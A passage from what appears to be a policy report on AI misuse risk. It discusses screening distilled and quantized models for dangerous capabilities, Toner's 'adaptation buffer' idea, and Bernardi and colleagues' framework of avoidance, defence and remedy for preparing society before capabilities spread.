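| Likely false alarms | Risks that price doesn't limit, such as most biological ones | Repeating tests that the original's results already cover | High benchmark scores without the skills for a real attack | Capabilities that open-weight models already offer | Few |

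Screening would produce many false alarms for quantized copies, because a copy of a model above the marks usually stays above them. Accepting the original's capability results for the copy would avoid most of these false alarms, and only the copy's behaviour would then need checking.

A distilled model that succeeds on one test may not succeed on another. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it achieved no full exploits on a separate set of 41 tasks, while leading American models managed 20. The article suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A screen based only on the network attack would have made K3 look closer to those models than it was.

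Developers behind the frontier will often set off these alarms. Matching a two-year-old model with a tenth of the compute requires efficiency to improve about 3.2-fold a year, which is close to the usual estimate. Most of these alarms would be false in one sense, because the best open-weight models have recently been only months behind the frontier and would already be more capable than the new model. The new model adds risk mainly if it is cheaper to run, has weaker safeguards or is unusually good at one dangerous skill. Screening can detect the dangerous skill, and price tracking can detect the lower running cost.

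### Preparing defences before a capability spreads

Testing one more model won't stop a dangerous capability that is already spreading. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. Frontier policies can concentrate on a few huge training runs, but policies aimed at a fixed capability must cover more people every year because the cost of reaching it keeps falling.

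Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that controlling nuclear weapons has been enormously costly even though they depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

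Toner would use the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability, to prepare defences. Governments and companies can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier or by delaying their spread, for example by keeping the strongest models private for a while. Defenders can also use the first thorough test of a flagship model to learn what cheaper models will soon be able to do. Tracking prices could then show how quickly the time is running out.

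Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, set out what defenders could do. Developer safeguards limit which capabilities exist and who can get them. Adaptation accepts that a capability will spread and tries to reduce the harm in three ways. For an attack on a power grid, these could be:

- Avoidance makes the attack harder to attempt or more likely to bring punishment, through better detection of intruders and agreements to prosecute them.
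- Defence makes it less likely to succeed, for example by using AI to find and patch flaws first.
- Remedy limits the damage if it does succeed, with backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid.

Bernardi and colleagues describe this as a cycle in which society assesses a risk, chooses a response, puts it in place and measures whether it worked. Evaluations, incident reports and data on how people use AI all contribute to the assessment.

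The main limit is time. Anthropic's framework warns that the most important defences, such as disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure, take years to build, whereas open-weight models have recently caught up with frontier models in months. The framework also calls for the US cybersecurity agency to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported software flaws as it does now, each in under seven days. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its dangers. Work on slow defences therefore has to start from forecasts, before an evaluation confirms that a model has the capability they guard against.

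Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving defenders no buffer. Toner limits the argument to misuse. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but they have no experience of controlling machines more capable than themselves.
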